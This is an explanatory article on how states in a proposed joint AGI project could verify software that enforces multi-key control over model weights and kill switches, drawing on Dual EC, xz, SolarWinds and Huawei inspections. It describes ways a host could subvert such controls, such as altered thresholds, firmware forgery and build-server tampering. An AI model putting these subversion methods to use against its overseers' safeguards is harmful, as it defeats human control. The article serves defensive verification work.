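# How States Can Verify the Shared Software That Controls a Joint AI Project

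## What the enforcement software does and what each state must be able to check

A joint AI project is a proposed arrangement in which several governments would pay for, build and control advanced AI systems together. No such project exists yet. The computers would have to be on some country's territory, and that country could one day lock its partners out and keep the results. A commonly proposed safeguard is a multi-key policy, under which nobody can run or copy the AI unless enough member states approve with their own keys. Software would have to enforce this policy, and it would run in a building that one member controls, so the other members need a way to check the software for themselves.

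### A proposal with nine founders

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, describes one version of a joint project in unusual detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He bases the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the vote and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

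Two technical devices would back up the voting rule. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, would stay encrypted. Each founder would hold a part, and decrypting the weights would require two thirds of the founders to agree. The data centres, half of them in the United States, would also have kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding member. MacAskill says both devices are meant to guard against American defection, such as a seizure of the data centres once AGI exists.

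MacAskill proposes the encryption scheme only "if technically feasible". According to the footnotes to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the United States might not accept the kill switches. The footnotes include a milder variant in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own, and they note that MacAskill has grown more hesitant about the whole idea. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a rival design, a partnership of mid-sized "bridge powers" without the United States or China. The same difficulty would remain, since some member would still have the machines.

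The footnotes suggest Shamir's Secret Sharing for splitting the key. With nine members and a threshold of six, a dealer hides the key *s* in a degree-five polynomial, f(x) = s + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵, where a₁ to a₅ are random and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The dealer then gives each member *i* the value f(i). Any six members can recover *s* because six points determine the polynomial, but five members learn nothing about *s* because their points fit every possible value of it equally well.

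Splitting the key into shares is mathematically sound, and it protects the weights from any five members while the model isn't running. To run the model, somebody has to combine six shares, which puts the whole key in the memory of a machine on the host's territory. A program must take in the shares, decrypt the weights, run only the approved job, and then erase the key. If the program secretly keeps a copy of the key, the host no longer needs the other members' shares to use the weights.

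### The parts of the software

In a simple case, the project has nine member states, any six of which can authorise an action, and one data centre, located in a member called the host state. The enforcement software has four parts of its own and depends on a fifth, the firmware, which is the low-level code that starts each chip and loads the software that runs on top of it.

| Part | What it does | What a hidden change would allow |
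|---|---|---|
| Approval checker | Counts the members' valid approvals of a request and compares the total with six | Five approvals pass as six, or a tenth key, unknown to the members, counts as one of theirs |
| Key release | Assembles the key, gives it to the machines in the request, erases it afterwards | A copy stays behind and the host uses the weights at will |
| Logging | Records each request, approval and release | The host runs the model and leaves no trace |
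| Updater | Installs new versions of the other parts | One state replaces the checker later, after the inspections end |
| Firmware | Starts the chip and loads the rest | Any part above it changes as it loads, while the machine still reports the approved version |

The change can be tiny. Where the checker's source code says "at least 6", a saboteur needs to alter one character.

The updater is easily overlooked but probably matters most over time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a related device, a small processor that sits beside an AI chip and enforces agreed limits on its use. They require the processor to accept an update if and only if enough parties from a list fixed in advance have authorised it. They also note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. One bad update could therefore give a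 single state control over all later ones.

A trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Here it includes the five parts above, as well as the operating system and the chips. Whether a state can check it depends largely on its size. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and that people found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years, after decades of scrutiny. Some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep separate systems apart on one computer, expose only tens of thousands of lines. Software that counts approvals and moves keys needs no graphics and few drivers, so its designers could aim for tens of thousands of lines too, which a small country's experts can read.

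### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every check that follows uses two tools from cryptography. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. The two words differ by a single bit, but their hashes have no visible resemblance. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two states can check whether they hold the same program by comparing 64 characters over the telephone.

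A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which everyone may have. Suppose a file's hash is the number 4, and a member's private key is 7. Its public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the member raises 4 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public key alone:

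16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4.

The result matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone swaps in a file whose hash is 5, the check still gives 4, which doesn't match, so it fails. With numbers this small, a forger can work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real keys of this type use numbers of 600 digits or more, which are impractical to factor on today's computers. A large quantum computer could factor them, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer a signature scheme that resists quantum attack.

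In the nine-member project, an approval is a member's signature on the hash of one exact request. Valid signatures from six different members open the lock.

### Five claims

A state that wants to rely on this arrangement has to be able to check five things.

1. **The source code does what the members agreed.** The tool is a joint audit, in which experts from several states read the code and the design.
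2. **The binary came from that source code.** People read source code, but machines run a binary, the instructions that a compiler produces from it. Reproducible builds let each state compile the source at home and get the same binary, bit for bit.
3. **Every member saw the same binary.** A transparency log, a public list that only grows, stops a supplier from showing one file to Canada and another to Japan.
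4. **The machines run that binary.** In remote attestation, a machine's hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded.
5. **The binary changes only when the members agree.** The updater demands six signatures and refuses to go back to old versions.

Verification fails if any one of these claims is false. Suppose the auditors reviewed the source code well, but no state rebuilt the binary, and the host's contractor inserted a back door during compilation. The later checks would all work correctly but protect the compromised program: the log would show all nine members the same file, attestation would confirm that the machines run it, and the members' own signatures would keep it in place. If the first three claims hold but attestation fails, the members have a sound program in their archives while the data centre runs a different one. If only the fifth claim fails, the data centre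 runs the correct program until the host installs its own version.

Baker and colleagues describe a different structure for checking AI treaties in general. It has six layers, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, and a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. A state might well want such independent layers around the data centre as a backstop, but within the software chain a strong link cannot make up for a weak one.

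*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates agreements to pool AI resources as highly verifiable already, because shared institutions tend to give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pool. One of its precedents is the European Coal and Steel Community, whose members could follow shipments and accounts. The rating applies only partly to a multi-key policy, which depends on events inside a chip that members can't follow in the same way. The paper says that existing technology allows rival states to verify each other's hardware and code, but that someone must first build or rebuild the systems with verification in mind.

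### Who might cheat

The host state is in the strongest position to defeat the enforcement software, because its engineers have physical access to the machines. Harack and colleagues write that unrestricted physical access lets states as capable as the great powers undermine every form of control built into hardware. For example, many chips refuse to run firmware without the manufacturer's signature, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker can make some chips accept a forgery by disturbing the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an online working draft, points out that an attacker can also build a replica, test methods on it in secret, and use only the reliable ones at the real site. The members therefore cannot rely on software alone, and need inspectors, seals or cameras to limit what the host's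 staff can do to the machines.

A state whose companies design the chips could compromise them without entering the building, because those companies normally hold the keys that sign firmware and their government could press them to sign a malicious version. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security researchers often distrust the factory but trust the designer, an assumption that rival governments cannot safely make. They add that firmware reports on itself, so malicious firmware might report that nothing is wrong. In MacAskill's plan, the United States, home to the leading chip designers, would also host half the computing power, giving it both physical access to machines and influence over the companies that design their chips. The bridge-power plan would separate these advantages, but its machines would probably still contain American-designed chips, and the United States would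 have signed no treaty.

If six of the nine members conspire, they break no rule, and software cannot protect the other three. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a smaller group could cheat. All the approvers sign a new, stricter version of the firmware, and a few of them secretly sign an extension that keeps the old version valid in their own data centres. This works only if an extension needs fewer signatures than an update. If both need six, two rival versions cannot both pass unless at least three members sign both, because any two groups of six among nine members share at least three (6 + 6 − 9 = 3).

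The last adversary is an outsider who wants to steal the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that it may be impossible to stop a motivated state from stealing them without government help. A joint project would have that help, but Harack and colleagues admit that every channel that lets members verify a system also gives attackers another way in.

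### Why a fair chance of detection can be enough

No defence will stop every attempt by opponents this capable, but it may not have to. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) defines an opponent that will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught, which fits diplomacy rather well. Earlier theory mostly assumed either parties who follow the rules while snooping or parties who will do anything. Aumann and Lindell give a protocol a deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1, which is the minimum probability that an attempt to cheat will be detected. In their basic protocol, one side prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other side opens one at random, so ε is 1/2. Using ten copies raises it to 9/10. They acknowledge that a cheat may still escape detection.

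The working draft on compute verification applies the idea to treaties between rival states. A state has no incentive to cheat when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. This reverses the defender's usual disadvantage, because a state that cheats covertly has to escape detection every time. If one check has only a 10% chance of exposing a tampered machine, thirty independent checks have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰). That figure depends on the checks being independent, and a trick that the host has perfected on a replica may beat all thirty for the same reason.

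The formula also implies that, because the probability of detection cannot exceed 1, even certain detection will not deter a government that would gain more from cheating than it would lose from the penalty. Lasting sole control of AGI might be worth that much. A government that reaches this conclusion may cheat openly, as in the seizure that MacAskill fears. Petrie and Aarne write that evidence of tampering deters a covert adversary, while an overt one calls for hardware that permanently disables itself when someone breaks in. The kill switches in MacAskill's plan serve the same purpose. Audits, rebuilds, logs and attestation are mainly useful against covert cheating.

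Deterrence is also weaker if a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction. A hash mismatch may point to sabotage, but a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software can also cause one. The working draft warns that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if members treat every mismatch as a violation, but if they ignore mismatches, the host can pass off sabotage as a malfunction. The draft proposes testing the system for typical false alarms before anyone relies on it, and agreeing in advance on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a finding of either error or malice.

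## Joint audits of the source code and design

A joint audit tests the first of the five claims, about the source code, before the data centre runs the program. The auditors must establish that the members agreed on a specification (an exact statement of what the software must do), that the code meets it, and that nobody has planted a weakness in the specification or the code.

Writing the specification takes work, because a rule such as "six of nine members must approve" leaves many questions open. Can a member withdraw its approval? Does an approval lapse after a week, or can the host use it a year later? If the power fails while the key is in memory, does the machine need six fresh approvals when it restarts? If the specification doesn't cover a case, a programmer decides how to handle it, and the auditors have nothing to compare the code with for that case.

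### How an audit would run

No treaty sets a procedure for auditing this kind of software, but experience elsewhere suggests one. The members would first set the scope by listing every file that can affect how the software behaves. Besides the main program, the list has to include third-party libraries, build scripts, test files and numerical constants, because attackers have used all of these. The members would then compute a hash of the whole collection to identify the version under review, so that nobody could change a file during the audit without the others noticing.

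Every member receives a complete copy of the source code and its history, the record of who changed which line and when. Members can easily compare their copies using Git, the system most programmers use to keep such records. Git identifies each version by a hash computed from the files and the previous version's identifier, so if two states' latest identifiers match, they have the same files and history. Git has long relied on an older hash function, SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the members should choose Git's SHA-256 option.

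National teams then review the code separately, at home and with their own tools, because a team that has seen another's conclusions tends to look in the same places. Before the teams exchange reports, each can send the others a hash of its own, and the exchange begins only after all nine hashes have arrived. If a team changes its report after reading the rest, the others can tell because the hash no longer matches. The hashes don't stop a team from leaving a flaw out of its original report.

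The findings go into a shared register, and each one needs a written answer. Repairs also need review, because they can introduce new problems. In 2019 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei introduced another major issue while fixing critical vulnerabilities in equipment that British networks used, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), which supervised Britain's inspection centre for the company's products.

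Finally, each state that is satisfied signs the hash of the audited version, and any state that declines to sign enters its reasons in the register.

### How planted flaws get past reviewers

A weakness can be in the specification itself, in which case code that follows the specification correctly will have the same weakness. The best-known suspected example is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a random number generator. Software makes cryptographic keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual EC was one of four generators in a standard that NIST, the US standards agency, published in June 2006. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic espionage agency, supplied it.

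Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain the trick. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and uses two public constants called P and Q. It computes its next state from P and its output from Q. The real constants are points on an elliptic curve, but a toy version with remainders after division by 23 works in the same way. Let Q be 5, P be 10 and the state be 4:

Output: 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4.

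Next state: 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18.

With large numbers, an outsider who sees the output cannot work back to the state. But whoever chose the constants may know that P is the cube of Q (5³ = 125, which leaves 10). That person can cube the output:

4³ = 64, which leaves 18.

This is the next state, and anyone who has it can compute every later output. In the real generator, the secret is a number d for which P = dQ. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the holder of d has to try at most 65,536 possibilities. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which they and other researchers put constants for which they knew d into widely used encryption libraries. They broke a connection made with one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in under three seconds on a cluster of 16 processors.

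Reviewers did notice a problem. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and co-author of the standard, asked in October 2004 where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked a safer way of generating Q and had barred him from discussing the idea publicly. In early 2006 academics showed that the generator's output was biased, but NIST published the standard anyway. Two Certicom employees had also found the trick by January 2005 and had applied for a patent. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the application, which included examples of how to exploit the generator, was public from July 2006.

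International review also failed to keep Dual EC out. At ISO, the worldwide standards body, 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved a draft without Dual EC. The United States objected to the entire document and sent a 153-page replacement that included the generator, as did the standard ISO released in 2005. Two Microsoft researchers explained the possible back door at a conference in August 2007, but NIST kept the algorithm. It told the public to stop using Dual EC only in 2013, after newspapers reported on secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden. By then, Dual EC was the default generator in BSAFE.

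Project Bullrun, Bernstein and Lange's research website, leaves open whether Dual EC's makers built it with a back door, and nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency holds the secret master key, d. An auditor doesn't need to settle either question, because a design that permits such a key should fail the audit whether or not anyone kept it.

Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, blames NIST's adoption of Dual EC DRBG on several things, including NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves and the drafting committee's tendency to ignore or play down outside criticism. In a draft of a related standard, Kelsey had noted that a passage on generators of this kind was at the limit of his competence and asked others, including NSA staff, to check it. NIST's advisers later recommended that the agency be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject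 it when necessary. A small member state in a joint project would be in much the same position as NIST was, unless it trains its own experts or hires some who are independent of the host.

Kelsey also points out that NIST's standards already contained a method for choosing P and Q that lets the choosers prove they don't know the secret, but nobody seems to have used it. In the joint project, the members could derive each constant from the hash of a sentence they pick together. Any state could repeat the calculation, and none would know a secret behind the result.

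If a member plants a back door of this kind for its own use, a rival may also be able to take it over. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its products. Somebody had replaced a few constants in Juniper's version of Dual EC, which let them decrypt customers' traffic.

The 2024 attack on xz came from someone who had become one of its maintainers. xz is a free compression program that comes with most Linux systems. In 2021, when one volunteer maintained it, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the volunteer to accept more help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the official releases. The releases of February and March 2024 contained a back door that let the holder of one private key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the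 program that administrators use to log in remotely.

Jia Tan had hidden the malicious machine code in two files that looked like damaged test data. Part of the script that extracted it during compilation wasn't in the public Git repository, only in the packaged release that Linux distributions downloaded. In another change, a stray full stop made a compatibility test fail every time, which switched off a protective feature in some builds. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the back door in late March because logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two large Linux distributions, but few machines in regular use.

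An audit team that compared the packaged release with the repository would have found the extra script. The audit therefore has to cover build scripts and test data, and states must compile the same copy that they audited. The history also matters because it shows who gained control over the releases and how quickly. The members could also require an engineer from a different state to approve every change, but after two years of good work, Jia Tan might well have obtained that approval.

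### Machine-checked proofs

Reading code can reveal flaws, but it cannot show that none remain. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore treats foreign software as untrusted even after inspection, unless a state can verify it formally. Formal verification means writing the specification in formal logic and proving that the code meets it for every possible input. A program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof.

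The most thorough example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. An Australian team finished the first proof in 2009. It covered about 8,700 lines of C code, ran to about 200,000 lines, and took some 20 person-years, including the work on tools. The proofs now extend from the specification to the binary on some processors. They rule out classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. They also cover integrity and confidentiality, so a program cannot alter or read another's data without permission.

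seL4's proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that the startup code and some short passages of assembly language are correct. Network cards and other devices can write directly to memory, bypassing the kernel, so the code that controls them needs its own verification or a verified wrapper around it. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, so a program might still leak a key by varying how long it takes to answer. Users don't have to trust the compiler on supported processors, because an automatic tool proves that the binary matches the C code. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick urges users to understand what the team has proved and under which conditions. If a state changes a setting or moves seL4 to another chip, the proof may no longer apply.

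A proof appeals to states that distrust each other because they can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. A proof can take years to find, but checking it is mechanical because each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules. Isabelle/HOL, the software used for the seL4 proofs, keeps the code that applies those rules small, so few lines have to be right. A state that distrusts even those lines could write its own checker and run the exported steps through it. Exporting a proof of this size would take some engineering, but the state would not have to rely on anything the host or its contractors said about the code. The seL4 developers advise anyone who worries about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

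A proof that code meets its specification does not catch mistakes in the specification. Suppose the specification requires the approval checker to accept any request with six valid signatures. Nine national proof checkers could confirm that the code does this, yet one member could sign six times, because the specification doesn't require the signatures to come from different members. Even if the members add that condition, the host could rerun a job approved last year unless the specification also limits each approval to one use. Dual EC would also have passed, since its code could be proved to compute its output from P and Q as the standard prescribes.

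The members can reduce this risk by proving facts about the specification itself. For instance, they could try to prove that the key stays locked whenever fewer than six members have signed, whatever messages the machine receives and in whatever order. That proof would fail on the first specification above, and the failure would reveal that one member could sign six times. The auditors still have to think of the right statements to prove, which takes imagination more than tools. The job is manageable because the rules for counting approvals should fit on a few pages.

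### What earlier inspections achieved

The best-documented case of a state inspecting code from a supplier it distrusts is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which Huawei opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 held the security clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers. A parliamentary committee wanted the government to employ them. According to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security*, a review kept them inside Huawei mainly to give them full access to equipment, code and design teams. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre, chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could act independently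 of Huawei's headquarters.

In 2018 the inspectors completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Many were elementary, such as default passwords. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) concluded that nobody could be confident that the source code in Banbury was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly. The computers on which Huawei compiled its products still held leftovers from earlier builds, some tools gave different results from one run to the next, and components with the same version number differed from each other. British officials had been asking for a more orderly process since 2010. The inspectors produced a repeatable build of one product, but no operator could install it because it depended on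 versions of other software that the networks didn't have.

The situation improved somewhat in 2019, when the centre matched source code to binaries for eight product builds, although the HCSEC Oversight Board described this as "a bespoke project" rather than a normal result of Huawei's process. Huawei supplied matching source code for eight builds in 2020 and promised to do so for all official releases sold to British carriers from that December. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) still found no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

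The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but a deliberate flaw would be hard to pick out in a product with hundreds of accidental ones, and an attacker may not need to plant any. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* presented the findings as a sign that the inspection model was working, as the board had also done. The inspectors did find the defects, which supports that view, but they had much less power to get them fixed.

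Some of the British centre's difficulties would not arise in a joint project. Britain's four operators used five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. It could not benefit from other countries' inspections because it had no proof that they used the same code. Nine states that audit one small program can pool their work. They could also require repeatable builds from the start, whereas Britain had to ask a supplier to overhaul its entire development process.

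Events outside the centre eventually undermined the British arrangement. American sanctions in 2020 forced Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC doubted that it could still give enough assurance about some products. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027 (Computer Weekly, *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*). The board's reports stopped being published after 2021, although work in Banbury was continuing at the time, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that by August 2026 ministers were seeking wider powers to exclude suppliers, this time without having to name them.

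Source-viewing centres offer governments much less than Banbury did. Microsoft has shown source code to governments since 2003 and has run dedicated centres since 2014, with sites including Brussels, Singapore and Beijing. Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened its first in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered its agencies to remove the company's products. Visitors read code on the company's premises and cannot take a copy home. Kaspersky also lets them compile the code and compare the result with the published product. These centres show that a company can open valuable code to rival governments and stay in business. But in a visit of a few days, governments can review only a small part of a program with millions of lines, and the company controls the computers they use. The review also doesn't cover later updates. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's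 software in June 2024, citing Russia's power over the company and antivirus programs' deep access to users' machines, neither of which a code review could have changed.

Nuclear inspectors and the states that hosted them needed to trust the same instrument. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to verify plutonium and uranium taken from weapons. A detector that measures a weapon component accurately also reveals secrets of its design. The partners therefore developed information barriers, devices that take the full measurement inside a sealed system and show only a red or green light. Green might mean that a container holds more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The host had to be sure that the device leaked nothing else, and the inspectors had to be sure that it wouldn't show green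 for an empty box.

In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, Britain worked on the same problem with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. They designed an information barrier together and kept the electronics simple so that both could understand every part. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed host, Britain played the inspecting state, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. One way to build trust in such a device is to make several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged one of ten copies, the inspectors have only a 10% chance of using it, and if it has rigged all ten, the inspectors will probably discover the tampering in their laboratory at home.

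Neither project reached routine use. The Trilateral Initiative ended without an agreement in force. The British and Norwegian researchers tested their device only on a substitute material. An instrument that stays in the host's custody between visits also remains hard to trust. Software is easier to verify in one respect, because every state can keep an exact copy and compare hashes, whereas no two detectors are identical. But the software runs on machines in the host's building, which are hard to trust for the same reason as the detectors.

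### Vetting an old design or making a new one

States in a hurry will want to use existing software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, compares using existing products with jointly designing new ones. It discusses the small processors that would sit beside AI chips, but most of the comparison also applies to enforcement software. Commercial products are quick to adopt, but their makers usually designed them to resist weaker attackers than hostile governments, and competition pushes companies to ship before they have tested thoroughly. Security functions are also often integrated with other proprietary parts, so a state may have to audit much more than the functions it needs. Aarne and Petrie prefer open-source components such as seL4, or OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open designs for security hardware.

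A design can be open and still contain a subtle flaw, and Aarne and Petrie cite Dual EC as a precedent. They propose a detailed review in which someone must justify every choice against the alternatives. Very suspicious states may accept only a new design, made jointly under the same rule. Kelsey's question about Q shows how the rule would work. He could have been given a calculation that anyone could repeat, and the reply he received instead should have been enough to stop the standard. A group that rejects every unexplained constant doesn't have to prove bad intent. Blocs that cannot work together at all could each supply a processor and have the two check each other.

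Aarne and Petrie expect the best approach to vary by component. Software, firmware and a chip's logical design are well suited to being checked after they are made. Physical protection against tampering is hard to check this way because it has no equivalent of a proof, so it may need a new joint design. They also expect an international body to start with an interim standard built from existing technology.

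For the enforcement software, a mix of existing and new code looks most sensible. The members could take an existing kernel with a proof, which people with no stake in the project have scrutinized for years, and write the approval checker and key release themselves. Those parts are specific to the treaty, so no existing product would suit them well, and they are small enough for every state to follow the discussion of each choice. New code brings new mistakes, which is a reason to write as little of it as possible.

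### Whether full access helps attackers

An audit team could exploit the flaws it finds instead of reporting them. Full source access lets up to nine governments, several with skilled intelligence services, study how the software protects the project's most valuable asset. Symantec, an American security firm, stopped letting governments review its source code, and its chief executive said in 2017 that the risk to its customers was unacceptable. The inspectors in Banbury normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 they withheld the full details of one flaw from Huawei until Britain had dealt with the danger to its own networks. The NCSC, which supervised the inspectors, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so others at GCHQ could have exploited the flaws the inspectors found.

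Keeping the source code secret would be worse for most members. The host's engineers run the machines and may have helped write the software, so they will know the code regardless of the rules. Secrecy would then keep it only from the eight states that have no other protection. A determined intelligence service can also search the binary for flaws without the source code, and AI systems that find flaws make this easier. Viewing rooms like Kaspersky's would limit copying, but a state could not use its own tools or compile the program at home, so it could not check the binary against the source code.

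Full access to the source code also does not expose the keys, which are the only secrets in a sound design. A state that has read every line still holds only one of the nine key shares. A flaw that bypasses the keys is a real danger, and a member that found one could keep it to itself. But the program is only a few tens of thousands of lines long, so any of the other eight teams might find it too.

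## How the same source code is made to give the same binary

Whoever controls the computer that compiles the source code can add instructions that appear in no source file, even after all nine members have agreed that the code is sound.

In 2020, attackers controlled the server that compiled Orion, a program from the American company SolarWinds that helps businesses and government agencies manage their networks. The US government later linked the attackers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Their malware waited for a compilation to start, swapped one source file for a version with a back door, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a routine update, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable builds*, point out that the source code repository never changed, so only a forensic inspection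 of the build machines exposed the tampering.

An auditor could have read the whole repository without finding the back door, and the signature on the update was genuine. A contractor working for the host state could tamper with the enforcement software in the same way. The other members can catch this by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes, as long as they don't use the host's build server, which could produce the same tampered binary every time. The comparison also works only if honest builds match bit for bit, but ordinary tools often produce different binaries from the same source code.

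### Why honest builds differ

In a build, a compiler translates each source file, a linker joins the pieces into one program, and a packaging tool puts the program into an archive with its documentation and settings. The output of each step can depend on which computer it runs on and when. These differences rarely affect what the program does, but they change its hash.

| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
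|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the time of the build into the file | Give every tool the same fixed date through a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| File order | Tools read files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the file names first |
| Paths | The compiler records the folder it worked in | Use a folder with an agreed name, or have the compiler record a standard path |
| Locale | Language and time-zone settings affect how tools sort names and print dates | Use the same settings everywhere |
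| Parallel steps | Processor cores finish their pieces in a different order each time | Join the pieces in a fixed order, or run that step on one core |
| Random numbers | A tool picks a random label or serial number | Supply a fixed seed, or calculate the label from the source |
| Changing dependencies | The build downloads the newest version of a library | Specify the exact version and hash of every library and tool |

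Sorting the file names removes the influence of the disk, but two computers may sort the same names differently unless they use the same sorting rules. Plain byte order puts capital letters before lowercase ones, so "Zone" comes before "approve", while a computer set to English may use dictionary order, which puts "approve" first.

Timestamps are the most familiar cause, and a toy example shows the damage they do. Suppose the compiled approval checker is just the number 69, for "six of nine", and the compiler adds the time of the build in seconds since the start of 1970. For the hash, take the whole number and keep the remainder after division by 97. Canada builds the program at midnight, universal time, on 1 May 2026, and Japan builds it an hour later:

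Canada: 691777593600, which leaves 7.

Japan: 691777597200, which leaves 18.

Both built the right program, but their hashes differ. The members now set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to 1775001600, which is midnight on 1 April, when somebody last changed the source code. The compiler uses this number instead of the clock:

Canada and Japan: 691775001600, which leaves 41.

Now suppose the host secretly lowers the threshold to five:

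Host: 591775001600, which leaves 36.

Canada and Japan both get the hash 41, so the host's 36 stands out. Before the fix, all three hashes would have differed, and the host could have attributed the difference to the clock.

Some causes are harder to guess. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps software distributions with this work, reported in February that a new version of GNOME Clocks, a desktop clock, had stopped being reproducible because the tool that made its sound files gave each file a different serial number. A developer solved the problem by switching to another tool. In May, the project reported that one package had recorded the version of the operating system kernel on the build machine. Another, the text-search program grep, matched on one rebuild server but not on another because part of the build fetched translations from a remote site. A package like this may reproduce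 for weeks and then stop when somebody edits a file on the remote site.

Developers have built tools to find what makes builds of the same source code differ. One, disorderfs, shuffles the order in which a disk lists its files, so that testing exposes any build that depends on the order. Another, diffoscope, unpacks two binaries layer by layer and shows where they differ. If the difference is a date in a manual page, the fix is usually obvious.

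The package managers Nix and Guix prevent many of these problems by isolating each build. A recipe lists everything the build needs, including the compiler, and gives a hash for every file the build downloads. The build runs in an environment that contains only the listed items, with no general access to the internet and no access to other programs on the machine. The finished program goes into a folder whose name normally includes a hash calculated from all the inputs, so changing one library changes the name.

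Isolation doesn't stop a tool from reading the clock or choosing a random number, so developers still have to fix those cases one at a time. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann studied a decade of Nix packages, and Reproducible Builds summarised their study in June 2026. They could rebuild nearly all the old packages, but far fewer of the early ones matched bit for bit. The share of exact matches rose to as much as 93% in 2024.

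### How far practice has come

*Bits from the release team*, an announcement of 10 May 2026, states that the Linux distribution Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Since 9 May, Debian's software has kept new packages that can't be reproduced out of testing, the branch that will become Debian 14. It also blocks new versions of packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Packages that already failed when the rule began can stay for now. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that maintainers could ask for an exception if they explained why they couldn't fix the problem.

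Debian runs two kinds of test. In the first, a stress test, a server builds a package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. The second tries to reproduce the binary that Debian ships, using a .buildinfo file, which lists the tools and versions used in the original build. Gevers notes that some people call the second test easy, but it is the one that matters to users because it checks the binary they install. A package could pass the stress test even if an attacker had tampered with the official build server, because neither test build came from that server.

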